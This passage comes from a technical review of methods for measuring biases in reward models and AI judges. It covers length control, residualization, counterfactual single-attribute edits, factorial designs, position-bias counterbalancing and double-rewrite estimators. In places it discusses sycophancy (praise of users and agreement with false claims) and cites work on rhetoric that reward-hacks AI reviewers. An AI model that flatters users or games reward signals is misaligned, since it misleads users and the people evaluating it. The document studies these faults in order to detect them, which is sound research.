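Kim and colleagues report win rates for small language models against Llama-2-7B-chat, both before and after length control. A model trained with an ordinary reward model won 28.5% of comparisons before and 19.0% after. A model trained with one of their retrained reward models won 32.6% before and 37.2% after, with answers about half as long. Length control widens the second model's lead from 4 points to 18, so most of the reported advantage depends on the adjustment. A third model, trained with the length-correction method ODIN, wrote the shortest answers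 of the three but won only 11.3% before and 12.2% after, so short answers alone did not produce a high adjusted score.

Other evaluations have extended the regression to surface features besides length. Weon and Kang note that Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, also adjusts for headers, bold text and lists. This addresses some of the imbalance that remains after controlling for length, but only for features that someone has chosen to measure.

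### Subtracting a fitted length curve

Huang and colleagues correct the rewards themselves, without retraining the reward model. They assume that a reward is the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x) = r*(x) + b(length of x).

Statistical adjustment estimates the length bias by averaging the rewards of all responses of about the same length. Suppose responses of around 1,000 characters average 2.0 points and those of around 1,500 average 2.6. The longer response in a pair with these lengths then has an estimated advantage of 0.6 points from length. Subtracting that from a raw margin of +0.5 in its favour leaves −0.1.

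The preferred version replaces the simple average with locally weighted regression. At each length, it fits a straight line to responses of similar length, giving more weight to the closest ones and less to outliers. It doesn't assume a single slope, so the resulting curve can be steep for short responses and flat for long ones. It still requires the bias to change gradually with length and the data to include enough responses of every length.

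Huang and colleagues tested the correction on 33 reward models with RewardBench. The average score rose by 3.1 points, and changes for individual models ranged from −1.0 to +9.2. A simpler correction, which deducts 0.001 points per character from every response's score, raised the average by 2.2 points. Models with a strong length bias gained more from the fitted curve, while those with little bias changed only slightly. The method also brought reward models' rankings of 184 language models closer to human preferences.

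The fixed deduction also ignores differences in reward scale between models. In the pronoun test, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the absolute gap between an occupation's male and female versions averaged 0.002 points for ArmoRM-8B and 27 points for Eurus-RM-7B. Deducting 0.1 points for 100 extra characters would far exceed the first gap and be negligible next to the second. A curve fitted to each model's own rewards adapts to that model's scale.

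Huang and colleagues' strongest assumption in fitting the curve is that the calibrated margin averages zero whatever the lengths of the two responses. This implies that longer responses are no better on average than shorter ones. If they are better, the curve includes part of their quality, and subtracting the curve removes that part. The curve also pools responses to different prompts. Responses to prompts that call for long answers may score high or low for reasons other than length, and the curve would include those differences as effects of length.

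The improvement on RewardBench doesn't rule this out. In any part of the benchmark where the better response is usually the shorter one, lowering the scores of long responses will raise accuracy even if the correction also removes some of the reward for quality. A fairer test needs responses whose quality is known and doesn't vary with length.

### A test with code

Weon and Kang built such a test from 353 short programming problems. For each problem, they took a correct solution and made a buggy version by changing one element of the code, such as an exponent. They then added comments and documentation to a copy of each. This gave four versions: correct and terse, correct and commented, buggy and terse, and buggy and commented. Running the code confirmed that the comments had not changed which versions passed the tests. Correct and buggy solutions were equally likely to be long, and if commented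 versions scored higher than terse ones, correctness could not explain the difference.

They scored all 1,412 versions with a public reward model from 2023. They then used residualization, which meant predicting the reward by regression from surface features, including comment style, and subtracting the prediction from the actual reward.

| Comparison within a problem | Raw | After residualization |
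|---|---|---|
| Reward for adding comments to correct code | +0.083 | −0.041 |
| Reward for adding comments to buggy code | +0.154 | +0.035 |
| Correct minus buggy, both terse | +0.158 | +0.160 |
| Correct minus buggy, both commented | +0.087 | +0.084 |
| Terse correct code beats commented buggy code | 50.7% | 58.6% |
| Commented correct code beats terse buggy code | 61.5% | 55.0% |

Comments alone raised the reward about as much as correctness did, so the raw reward model did no better than chance when the buggy solution had comments and the correct one didn't. Residualization made both comment effects statistically indistinguishable from zero and hardly changed the reward for correctness.

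Correcting for length alone increased the effect of documentation from +0.08 to +0.62 on correct code and from +0.15 to +0.68 on buggy code. Full documentation raised the reward and a single bare comment line lowered it, although both make the code longer, and no single length variable can represent both effects. The slope of the linear correction must have been negative, since it raised the documentation effects. Longer code therefore scored lower overall, even though documentation raised the reward within each problem. The slope probably reflected differences between problems, which is another reason to estimate it from comparisons within a prompt. Weon and Kang also tried nonlinear length corrections, but none removed all of the comment effects.

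Even the correction with several features worked only for the kind of edit it was fitted on. On three other styles of comment, it overcorrected one effect, reduced another and enlarged the third.

### When adjustment removes quality

Residualization left the reward for correctness intact because the design made comments equally common in correct and buggy code. The result changes if length and quality go together. Let the reward be quality plus a length bonus, r = q + bL, and suppose that quality itself rises with length, q = kL + e, where e is the part of quality unrelated to length. Then

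r = (b + k)L + e.

Regressing reward on length gives a slope of b + k. Subtracting the fitted part leaves only e, so the correction removes both the bonus bL and the real quality kL. In the earlier example, the slope was 0.01 points per token. If half of that is bonus and half is quality, the researcher should subtract only 0.30 points for the 60 extra tokens, which would make the adjusted margin zero instead of −0.30. The researcher can't tell from the rewards and lengths alone how the slope divides between b and k.

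Weon and Kang produced this situation by changing which versions of the code entered their sample. They varied the association between comments and correctness from none, with comments equally common in correct and buggy solutions, to complete, with comments on all of the correct solutions and none of the buggy ones. Along with the reward model, they tested three LLM judges that were already good at telling correct code from buggy code. Residualization did the judges no harm when there was no association, but when the association was complete, it lowered the rate at which they ranked correct code above buggy code by 27 to 33 percentage points.

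Surface features came to predict the judges' scores because those features now predicted correctness, not because the judges had started rewarding comments. The judges' uncorrected performance stayed about the same throughout. For Claude Opus 5, the share of score variance that surface features explained rose from zero to 71%. Treating that figure as a measure of bias and correcting for it would have made a sound judge worse.

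Weon and Kang found a similar drawback in existing data, using models that score how relevant a sentence is to a question. In one dataset, residualization raised the probability that a relevant sentence outranks an irrelevant one from 71% to 88% among the cases that surface features alone would misclassify, but lowered it from 93% to 84% over the whole dataset. They recommend publishing the two figures together as a diagnosis that supplements the raw score rather than replacing it.

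They also looked for warning signs that a researcher could check for before making a correction. In simulations where they knew how quality and surface features were related, some harmful corrections passed every check. Ruling out such harm requires evidence from outside the scores, such as edits that change a response's surface features while a test confirms that its quality is unchanged.

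## Changing one attribute at a time

Controlling for length addresses only one confounder. A warm answer may also be more confident, less specific or more often correct than the cool answer it is compared with, and researchers can't match existing text on every attribute. In factor isolation, they instead take one response, change a single attribute, keep the rest the same, and compare the scores of the two versions.

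In symbols, let y(a, z) be a response in which a is 1 if the attribute is present and 0 if not, and z stands for everything else about the response that could affect the reward. For a prompt x, the effect of the attribute is

r(x, y(1, z)) − r(x, y(0, z)).

The two versions form a counterfactual pair and must have the same z. The average treatment effect is the mean of this margin over many pairs.

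Recorded speech allows a nearly perfect single-attribute test because loudness can be changed on its own. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested six speech judges, which are models that rate the quality of audio clips. They changed a clip's loudness by multiplying its sound wave by a constant. An increase of 6 decibels roughly doubles the height of the wave and leaves the words, voice and pace unchanged. All five judges that compare clips in pairs favoured the louder version, with preference rates of 54% to 62%. In text, almost any rewording affects several attributes, so edits only approximate a single-attribute change.

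### Sorting, rating and improving

Sorting existing responses into warm and cool doesn't isolate warmth, because the two groups also differ in other ways. Deliberately editing a response can give a different result. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to track seven attributes inside a reward model, using both natural differences between responses and controlled rewrites. When a rewrite increased or decreased an attribute, the network's measure of it moved in the right direction 99% of the time, compared with 75% when the network was trained without the signal from rewrites. Some of that gap is unsurprising, since the test also used rewrites, but a measure that looks sound on existing text can evidently respond the wrong way to an edit.

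Asking a judge to rate the warmth of a response shows how warm the response is, but not how warmth affects the reward. Asking the judge to explain its preference doesn't solve this either. Huo and colleagues searched the explanations of one speech judge, UniSRM, for references to loudness. None used "loud" or "volume", and fewer than 1% mentioned amplitude, decibels or level, even though UniSRM favoured the louder clips.

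An editor who rewrites a response "to be better" may correct an error, cut some filler and add a heading all at once. If the score rises, the reward model's ranking matches the editor's judgment, but the researcher can't tell which change raised it.

### Building a counterfactual pair

The first step is to define the attribute narrowly enough that two people would agree on which version has more of it. "A friendly opening phrase" is easier to edit and check than "warmth". The edit instruction should then state what to change and what to keep, including the facts, hedges, formatting and word count.

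Suppose the cool answer to a question about hard-boiled eggs is "Boil the egg for nine minutes, then cool it in cold water for a minute." A language model asked for a warm version of the same length might write "Happy to help! Boil the egg for nine minutes, then cool it in cold water." Both have 15 words, but the second omits the cooling time and adds an exclamation mark. A cleaner pair would keep the full instructions in both versions and open one with "Here's the method." and the other with "Happy to help." The comparison would then measure the effect of warmth relative to a neutral opening rather than to no opening.

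Simple automatic checks can reject the worst edits. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training reward models to rely less on surface features. It edits responses by fixed rules, such as removing formatting or replacing flattering phrases with neutral ones, instead of asking a language model to rewrite them. A filter then discards any edit that is empty or identical to the original. Each edit must also share at least 55% of its tokens with the original, or 75% for code and 85% for mathematics. Code and mathematics edits must also keep every number.

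These checks catch badly damaged text, but they can miss small edits that change the meaning. Adding "not" to "It is safe to take these two medicines together" reverses the advice but leaves the token overlap at 90% or more. The checks also don't establish that the target attribute changed, since an edit that only moved a comma would pass. The *DynaCF* paper acknowledges that its edits may occasionally alter useful information or fail to remove the intended feature.

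A manipulation check tests whether the target attribute changed and whether the others stayed the same. Suppose that across 200 warmth pairs, the average warmth rating rises from 2.1 to 3.9 out of 5, the average length goes from 120 to 121 words, and the average number of hedges falls from 1.5 to 0.6. The edits raised warmth and barely changed length, but they also removed more than half of the hedges. If the reward model penalises hedging, the loss of hedges will make its preference for warmth look stronger than it is.

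The researcher should report the average absolute change in length as well as the mean change, because the mean would be zero if half of the pairs gained 20 words and half lost 20. It also helps to run the edit in both directions. *BIASREDUCER* includes a check that lengthening and shortening a response produce roughly symmetrical changes inside the reward model. If they don't, the rewriting itself may be affecting the result, which a second rewrite can partly correct.

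### Sycophancy as a bundle of attributes

Many everyday names for attributes cover several things at once. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their sycophancy edit with a nine-word sentence saying that research shows exercise is healthy. The sycophantic version, at 24 words, tells the user they are right to ask, calls the question insightful, adds enthusiasm and drops the mention of research. If a reward model scores this version higher, the cause could be the praise, the agreement, the enthusiasm or the length. Their example of a length edit also adds technical detail and the hedge "may". The pairs they actually scored went through a second rewrite to remove side effects, but that can't separate praise from agreement if the edit was meant to add both.

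Researchers don't agree on which attributes make up sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) started from nine preliminary facets, including agreement, disagreement, hedging and excitement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) excludes warmth, politeness and genuine agreement unless the response also compromises something like factual grounding or appropriate correction. By that definition, a pair of correct answers that differ only in warmth doesn't test sycophancy. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement (adopting the user's position) from praise (positively evaluating the user or their work).

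Each meaning therefore needs its own pair. Suppose a user says they believe that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks for the answer:

| Meaning of "sycophancy" | Version without it | Version with it |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Here is the answer: 6. | What a brilliant question: 6. |
| Agreement with a false claim | The answer is 7. | The answer is 5. |
| Warm tone | Here is the answer: 6. | Happy to help you: 6. |

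The middle row compares 5 with 7 because both are wrong by one, so the main difference between them is that 5 matches the user's claim. Comparing 5 with the correct answer, 6, would change both agreement and correctness.

There is good evidence that language models represent some of these behaviours separately. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) built a dataset that independently varied whether the user's claim was correct and whether praise was present. They included control phrases such as "perfectly adequate", which sounds like praise but isn't, so that the results wouldn't depend on individual words. They then adjusted the models' internal activity to strengthen or weaken agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, or praise. Each adjustment changed the targeted behaviour strongly and the other two much less.

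The experiment tested models that write responses, so it doesn't show that reward models also treat praise and agreement separately. But given its results, it isn't safe to assume that one sycophancy pair can represent all the others. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) makes the related point that two models with the same sycophancy score may fail for different reasons and need different fixes.

### Attributes that cannot be fully separated

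If the user's claim is true, agreeing with it and being correct are the same thing, and no edit can change one without the other. A researcher can still estimate the two effects by changing the user's claim. Let A be the reward for agreement and C the reward for correctness. If the user claims 5, the margin of the answer 5 over the answer 6 is A − C. If the user claims 6, the margin of 6 over 5 is A + C. Suppose these margins are −0.6 and +1.4. Then

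A = (−0.6 + 1.4) / 2 = 0.4, and C = (1.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.0.

The calculation assumes that agreement has the same effect on the score whether the user is right or wrong. Comparing 5 with 7 partly tests this assumption, because if it holds, the margin between them should also be about 0.4.

Hedging is harder to isolate. Removing "may" from "this may help" turns a possibility into a firm claim, which changes the content as well as the tone. *BIASREDUCER* uses controlled rewrites for six of its seven attributes but relies on existing text for hedging. A researcher could keep the strength of the claim fixed by comparing "may" with "it is possible that", but this would test the style of hedging rather than its presence. If the test adds or removes hedging, the result is best described as the effect of a hedged, weaker claim.

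When attributes can't be fully separated, extra comparisons can still rule out some explanations. Huo and colleagues compared 149 simplified sentences, read aloud, with fuller versions of the same sentences from Wikipedia. On average, the five pairwise judges preferred the fuller version 71% of the time. The fuller clips were longer, so the researchers also lengthened the simple clips by adding silence or repeating the speech. Neither change made the judges favor the simple clips more. They preferred the padded clips to the unaltered simple clips 41% of the time, mostly because UniSRM strongly favored the unaltered ones, and the repeated clips 46% of the time. They still preferred the fuller version 70% of the time when the simple clip was padded to the same duration. Duration therefore doesn't explain the preference, though vocabulary, sentence structure or detail still could.

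### Crossing two attributes

In a one-at-a-time design, the researcher starts from a base response and changes each attribute separately, so every effect describes a change to that base. A factorial design scores every combination of the attributes. The difference matters when an attribute raises the reward in one context and lowers it in another, as in this invented example:

| | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Effect of correctness |
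|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 0.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Warm tone | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Effect of warmth | +0.8 | −0.4 | |

Warmth adds 0.8 points to a wrong answer and takes 0.4 from a correct one. Its average effect is (0.8 − 0.4) / 2 = +0.2, which describes neither case. A researcher who reported only this average would say that the reward model mildly favors warmth. They would miss that it scores a warm wrong answer above a warm correct one, a serious fault if the language model in training always writes warmly. (Averages across different attributes can hide effects in a similar way.)

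Two attributes interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Here the interaction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. A study that changed one attribute at a time, starting from the neutral, wrong answer, would find effects of +0.8 for warmth and +1.0 for correctness. Adding these effects predicts a score of 1.8 for a warm, correct answer, but the actual score is 0.6.

The average of +0.2 also gives wrong and correct answers equal weight. If only 10% of answers are wrong, the average effect of warmth is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (−0.4) = −0.28. The average changes sign when a third of the answers are wrong. Two researchers could use the same reward model and the same edit and reach opposite conclusions because one had harder questions, which produced more wrong answers.

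One of the six speech judges, SpeechJudge-BTRM, showed an interaction like this. It takes a target text along with the audio. Huo and colleagues found that it preferred the fuller clips 71% of the time when the target was the simplified sentence, but only 26% of the time when the target was the fuller one. The average over both targets was 48%, which looks like indifference.

Crossing factors can also separate two failures that look the same in one condition. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) distinguish giving in to social pressure from ignoring the evidence in the prompt. They crossed three levels of pressure, in which a supposed authority asserts an opinion, with two contexts, one supporting the opinion and one opposing it. If the context supports the opinion, a response that agrees may reflect either the pressure or the evidence. If the context opposes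 it, the response has to go against either the authority or the evidence. As a manipulation check on the prompts rather than the responses, they used a separate language model to confirm, before adding pressure, that the two contexts produced contradictory answers, and discarded any question that still failed after five attempts.

### The number of combinations

With k attributes that are each present or absent, a full factorial design needs 2^k versions of each response. Two attributes need four versions, as in the earlier test with code, and three need eight. The seven attributes in *BIASREDUCER* would need 128, so a study with 100 prompts would require 12,800 responses. A one-at-a-time design needs only k + 1 versions, or eight for seven attributes, but it can't detect interactions between attributes.

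A fractional factorial design tests a chosen, balanced subset of the attribute combinations. Each attribute is present in half of the versions, and within that half, every other attribute is present half the time. This requires far fewer versions than testing every combination, but it makes some effects impossible to tell apart.

Suppose a researcher adds a third attribute to the warmth example, list formatting, which has no effect on the reward. The full design has eight combinations, but the researcher tests only four and puts lists only in the warm, correct version and the neutral, wrong one. Those two score 0.6 and 0.0, an average of 0.3. The two versions without lists score 0.8 and 1.0, an average of 0.9. Lists therefore appear to lower the reward by 0.6 points, but the difference comes from the interaction between warmth and correctness.

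Larger fractions reduce this problem. For seven attributes, a standard design with 16 of the 128 cells separates each attribute's average effect from every two-way interaction, and one with 64 cells also separates the two-way interactions from one another. Both designs assume that interactions among three or more attributes are negligible. Fractional designs work well for screening many attributes, but if a researcher already suspects that an attribute interacts with correctness, testing all four combinations of those two is safer.

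### Presentation order

The order of a pair can't affect an ordinary reward model, but it can affect a judge that compares two responses directly. In the test with simple and fuller sentences, the judge SpeechJudge-GRM picked the second clip in 91.6% of its decisive comparisons. If Huo and colleagues had always played the fuller clip second, they would have found an overwhelming preference for it, and the opposite if they had always played it first. Other judges had a weaker position bias, and two of them favored the first clip.

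The remedy is order counterbalancing, or running every comparison in both orders. Huo and colleagues gave the edited clip 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, then averaged the two results for each pair. If a judge always picks the second clip, the edited clip scores 1 in one order and 0 in the other, which averages to 0.5. After averaging, SpeechJudge-GRM's preference for the fuller clips was 57%.

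Averaging the two orders also pulls real preferences towards 50%. Suppose a judge follows position on 90 of 100 pairs and picks the fuller clip in both orders on the other 10. Its average is (90 × 0.5 + 10 × 1) / 100 = 55%, even though it chose the fuller clip whenever position didn't decide the verdict. A result near 50% can therefore mean either that the attribute has little effect or that position outweighs it. To tell these apart, researchers should report how much the verdict changes with the order. In the test of emotional speech, the average gap between the two orders ranged from 0.10 for the judge SQ-LLM to 0.80 for UniSRM, on a scale from 0 to 1.

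## Correcting for unwanted changes when a language model rewrites a response

Researchers who need thousands of counterfactual pairs usually have a language model write them, and the model tends to change more than the instruction asks for. When Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to shorten a film review and change nothing else, it also removed the HTML line-break tags. Asked to lengthen "When was the last time you compared an Orc IRL to WoW?", it spelled out both abbreviations and switched to a formal tone. These unrequested changes to other attributes are called off-target changes. If a reward model gives tidy prose higher scores, tidying alone raises the rewrite's score, and researchers who compare it with the original will wrongly attribute the gain to the target attribute.

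Better instructions reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses language-model rewrites to train reward models, calls ideal text counterfactuals intractable and treats its own rewrites as approximations. Reber and colleagues presented RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. It tries to cancel the errors in imperfect rewrites by rewriting each response twice and comparing the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original.

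### Naive, single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates

Each response y to a prompt has reward r(y). In the dataset, n1 responses have the attribute and n0 lack it. Re(y, 1) is the language model's rewrite of y with the attribute, and Re(y, 0) is its rewrite without it.

The naive estimator involves no rewriting:

naive = (mean reward of the n1 responses with the attribute) − (mean reward of the n0 responses without it).

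Any confounder in the dataset goes straight into this figure. The single-rewrite estimator instead compares each response with its own rewrite:

- if y has the attribute: r(y) − r(Re(y, 0))
- if y lacks it: r(Re(y, 1)) − r(y)

Both texts now come from the same response, so the dataset's confounders drop out. But only one of the two texts has been through the language model. The double rewrite fixes that by sending the first rewrite back to its starting value:

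- if y has the attribute: r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0))
- if y lacks it: r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Averaging these margins gives three estimates:

ATT = (1/n1) × Σ [r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0))], over responses that have the attribute

ATU = (1/n0) × Σ [r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))], over responses that lack it

ATE = (n1 × ATT + n0 × ATU) / (n1 + n0)

The abbreviations come from causal inference and stand for the average treatment effect on the treated, on the untreated, and overall. The first two can differ a lot. Making a helpful answer unhelpful may lower the reward more than making an unhelpful answer helpful raises it, so a researcher should decide which effect matters before averaging them. For an LLM judge that compares two responses directly, Reber and colleagues replace each difference in reward with the judge's verdict on the two rewrites.

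### A review full of typos

Suppose that positive sentiment is worth 0.2 points to a reward model, and that GPT-4o corrects the typos in anything it rewrites, which is worth another 0.5 (invented figures). A positive review full of typos scores 1.0. The negative rewrite loses 0.2 for sentiment and gains 0.5 for spelling, so it scores 1.3. The second rewrite makes the review positive again, finds no typos left to correct, and scores 1.5. The same steps for an equally misspelt negative review give the second row:

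| Original review | Original | First rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite | Single-rewrite effect | Double-rewrite effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 − 1.3 = −0.3 | 1.5 − 1.3 = +0.2 |
| Negative | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 − 0.8 = +0.7 | 1.5 − 1.3 = +0.2 |

Both texts in the double-rewrite comparison have correct spelling, so the 0.5 points cancel out. The single-rewrite estimate is −0.3 for the positive review, which is 0.5 too low, and 0.7 for the negative one, which is 0.5 too high. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, these errors cancel and the overall single-rewrite estimate is 0.2, which is correct. If 80% of the reviews are positive, the estimate is 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.7 = −0.10, which has the wrong sign.

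In one of Reber and colleagues' experiments, the target attribute is whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should hardly affect a reward model's score. One review opens with "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date". The first rewrite begins with "Picture" and the second with "Imagine" again, and both correct the misspellings. The public reward model ArmoRM scored the original 0.064, the first rewrite 0.096 and the second 0.095. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would put the effect of the opening vowel at −0.032, while comparing the two rewrites puts it at −0.001.

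### What the theorem assumes

Reber and colleagues prove, under two assumptions, that the double-rewrite estimates are unbiased (right on average) and consistent (they approach the true effect as the number of responses grows). The proof divides a response into three parts: the target attribute W, the features Z that a rewrite does not change, such as topic and language, and the features ξ that it may change, such as punctuation and word choice.

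1. Every rewrite replaces ξ with a random draw from one distribution, which depends on the rewriting method. The draw doesn't depend on whether the rewrite adds the attribute or removes it.
2. The reward is a sum, r = f(W, Z) + g(ξ), so off-target changes add to the reward without interacting with anything else.

The two texts in a double-rewrite pair score f(1, Z) + g(ξ″) and f(0, Z) + g(ξ′), where ξ′ and ξ″ are draws from the same distribution. On average g(ξ″) equals g(ξ′), so the expected difference in score is f(1, Z) − f(0, Z), the effect of the attribute.

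If the second assumption fails, RATE still measures a real effect, but one that applies to text in the rewriting model's style. Suppose that correct spelling adds 0.5 points to the score of a positive review but 0.3 to that of a negative one. The double rewrite then gives a sentiment effect of 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4, compared with 0.2 in the misspelt originals. The 0.4 may be more relevant to a developer whose assistant already writes clean text.

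### The length gap that remains

The first assumption is harder to accept. For example, rewriting an answer to be more helpful usually lengthens it, and rewriting it to be less helpful usually shortens it. Suppose each rewrite changes the length by 50 tokens. A helpful answer of 150 tokens goes down to 100 and back up to 150, so the double rewrite compares a 150-token answer with a 100-token one. An unhelpful answer of 100 tokens goes up to 150 and back down to 100, which leaves the same gap. If the reward model adds 0.01 points per token, length contributes 0.5 points to the apparent effect of helpfulness.

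Typo repair cancelled because both rewrites did it. Length doesn't cancel because the two rewrites push it in opposite directions. If g1 is the average reward from off-target features in texts rewritten to have the attribute, and g0 the average in texts rewritten to lack it, the expected double-rewrite margin is

effect + (g1 − g0).

Here length adds 1.5 points to the scores of the 150-token texts and 1.0 to those of the 100-token texts, so g1 − g0 is 0.5. Collecting more responses makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

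The unwanted changes may also differ in size between the two rewrite directions. A double-rewrite margin compares the texts before and after the second rewrite, so it includes only the unwanted change from that rewrite. Suppose "more helpful" rewrites add 50 tokens but "less helpful" rewrites remove only 30. The helpful answer goes from 150 tokens to 120 to 170, a gap of 50, and the unhelpful one goes from 100 to 150 to 120, a gap of 30. Length then adds 0.5 points to the ATT and 0.3 to the ATU, and a researcher could mistake the difference for a real asymmetry in how the reward model scores helpfulness.

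If a more helpful response needs more words, the double-rewrite estimate is close to the total effect of helpfulness, including the part due to length. The difference in length is an error only if the researcher wants the effect at a fixed length, which requires a separate length control. Bharadwaj and colleagues apply the double rewrite to five attributes and aim for roughly equal lengths within each pair.

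Reber and colleagues study length as a target attribute, but they don't report the lengths of their rewrites for helpfulness, complexity or sentiment. An example they print in full for complexity suggests that they should have. The original simple answer has 94 words, the complex rewrite has 88, and the second rewrite, which is simple again, has 77. The complex rewrite is six words shorter than the original, used in the single-rewrite comparison, and 11 words longer than the second rewrite, used in the double-rewrite comparison. In this case, the second rewrite reversed the length gap and widened it.

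### Information that the second rewrite cannot restore

The double rewrite also depends on the second rewrite restoring the attribute. For helpfulness this often fails, because a less helpful answer may no longer contain the facts. In one HelpSteer example, a user asks for hits from the early 2000s and the original answer lists five songs. GPT-4o's less helpful version is "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When told to make that more helpful, GPT-4o added "Of course!" and a remark about songs the user might enjoy exploring, but no songs. ArmoRM scored the original 0.102, the less helpful version 0.059 and the second rewrite 0.068. The single-rewrite effect is therefore 0.043, but the double-rewrite effect is only 0.009 because it compares two useless answers.

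This wasn't an isolated case. Reber and colleagues also print a random sample of eight HelpSteer responses with their helpfulness rewrites. Seven of the responses started out as helpful, and their printed scores give an average effect of 0.038 by single rewrite and almost exactly zero by double rewrite. Seven responses are far too few to estimate the effect, and GPT-4o appears to have left one of them unchanged. But several of the second rewrites clearly aren't helpful. GPT-4o had reduced a summary of treatments for anxiety to "There are pills and talking." When it had to make that helpful again, it asked what the user needed help with. A zero from such pairs is weak evidence about whether ArmoRM rewards helpfulness.

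Reber and colleagues partly anticipate this. They acknowledge that their rewriting model doesn't see the prompt, which is a limitation for attributes like helpfulness, and they warn that safety-trained models resist making text less helpful. They also found that GPT-4o sometimes answered a response phrased as a question instead of rewriting it, so they added an instruction against that. Rewriting for sentiment can also go wrong when the original text is neutral. In a neutral question about folding clothes, two rewrites changed "always the same size" to "annoyingly the same size". They advise reading samples, revising the instruction and repeating. A simple addition would be to check that the second rewrite keeps the original's facts before using the pair.

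### Tests with induced correlations

Nobody knows the true effect of an attribute on a real reward model, so Reber and colleagues built a test in which they could assume what it was. They used the positive-sentiment score from DistilBERT, a small and accurate sentiment classifier, as the reward, and length as the target attribute. Making a review longer shouldn't make it more positive, so the true effect should be close to zero.

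They then drew 11 datasets of about 9,100 IMDB film reviews each. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. From one dataset to the next, the share of long reviews rose among the positive ones and fell among the negative ones, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. In that last dataset, a naive comparison of long with short reviews is the same as a comparison of positive with negative ones. The naive estimate became large, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero throughout.

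A second test used ArmoRM and sets of 5,148 responses from HelpSteer in which helpfulness was increasingly correlated with complexity. RATE's estimate again stayed stable while the naive one changed. Stability is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer, which this test lacks, because an estimate with a constant 0.5-point error from a length gap would be just as stable. The DistilBERT test does have a known answer, but spelling and formatting probably have little effect on a sentiment classifier's scores, so a single rewrite might have passed it too. Together, the tests are good evidence that RATE is robust to confounders in the dataset, but much weaker evidence that it removes the errors that rewriting introduces.

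### Where the estimates part on public reward models

Reber and colleagues also applied the naive estimator and RATE to three public reward models that scored well on RewardBench. For FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, the naive estimate of length bias was clearly larger than RATE's, and they suggest that earlier reports may have overstated this bias because of correlations in the evaluation data. The developers of OffsetBias-RM designed it to correct several suspected biases of FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, including length. By RATE's estimate, they removed the length bias but introduced a penalty for complexity. ArmoRM had little length bias and no complexity penalty.

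The penalty for complexity is the most useful of these findings because a check on length alone would have missed it. A length difference between the complex and simple rewrites probably doesn't explain the penalty, since RATE found almost no length effect in the same model.

To test whether the second rewrite matters in practice, they estimated the effect of length on ArmoRM's scores with single and double rewrites, using answers from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations. All three estimates (ATT, ATU and ATE) differed substantially between the two methods. The average effect also differs in the eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers that they print, at 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with a double rewrite.

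In another example, the second rewrite changes the sign of the estimated effect of length. An answer about why it feels good to shake one's limbs after stretching has 71 words and scores 0.113. The longer rewrite has 117 words and scores 0.127, which suggests that ArmoRM rewards length. But when GPT-4o cut the longer version to 56 words, the score rose again, to 0.138, so the double-rewrite effect of length is −0.011. Both rewrites repair a garbled clause in the original about "opposing muscles to contract", which may explain the first gain.

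The second rewrite adds little expense. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 for both rounds of rewriting on 25,000 film reviews.

### Later checks and alternatives

Researchers can check for differences between the two directions by rating the rewrites. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini adds or removes features in a sample of 50 response pairs, then GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score each rewrite from 1 to 10 for changing the target feature and preserving everything else. The test compares a direct instruction with a procedure that first checks that the feature applies to the response, then points the rewriting model to the relevant passage. Averaging the scores separately for additions and removals would show whether one direction goes wrong more often. Equal averages wouldn't establish the theorem's first assumption, though, because a judge could lower the score equally for 50 added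 tokens and 50 removed tokens.

Another design avoids the return trip. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) tests how six rhetorical features of scientific papers affect the ratings of AI reviewers. For each feature, each rewriting model produces one version with more of the feature and one with less, both directly from the same original, for a total of 2,880 manuscripts. In the typo example, this design would compare 1.5 with 1.3 and find the correct difference of 0.2. It also suits the song list better, since an answer that loses its songs in one version can keep them in the other. It doesn't solve the length problem, though, because if one version gains 50 tokens and the other loses 50, they end up 100 tokens apart.

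*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generates counterfactual texts from a causal model instead of editing finished text. The researchers specify how concepts such as a job applicant's race and qualifications depend on one another, and a language model writes a text from the resulting values. To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, update the concepts that depend on it, and generate the text again with the same template and author persona. They used this method on tasks such as disease detection and CV screening. A researcher using it has to state in advance whether length depends on helpfulness, which settles the question that RATE leaves open. However, the method works only for synthetic text, so it can't show how a reward model treats existing responses.

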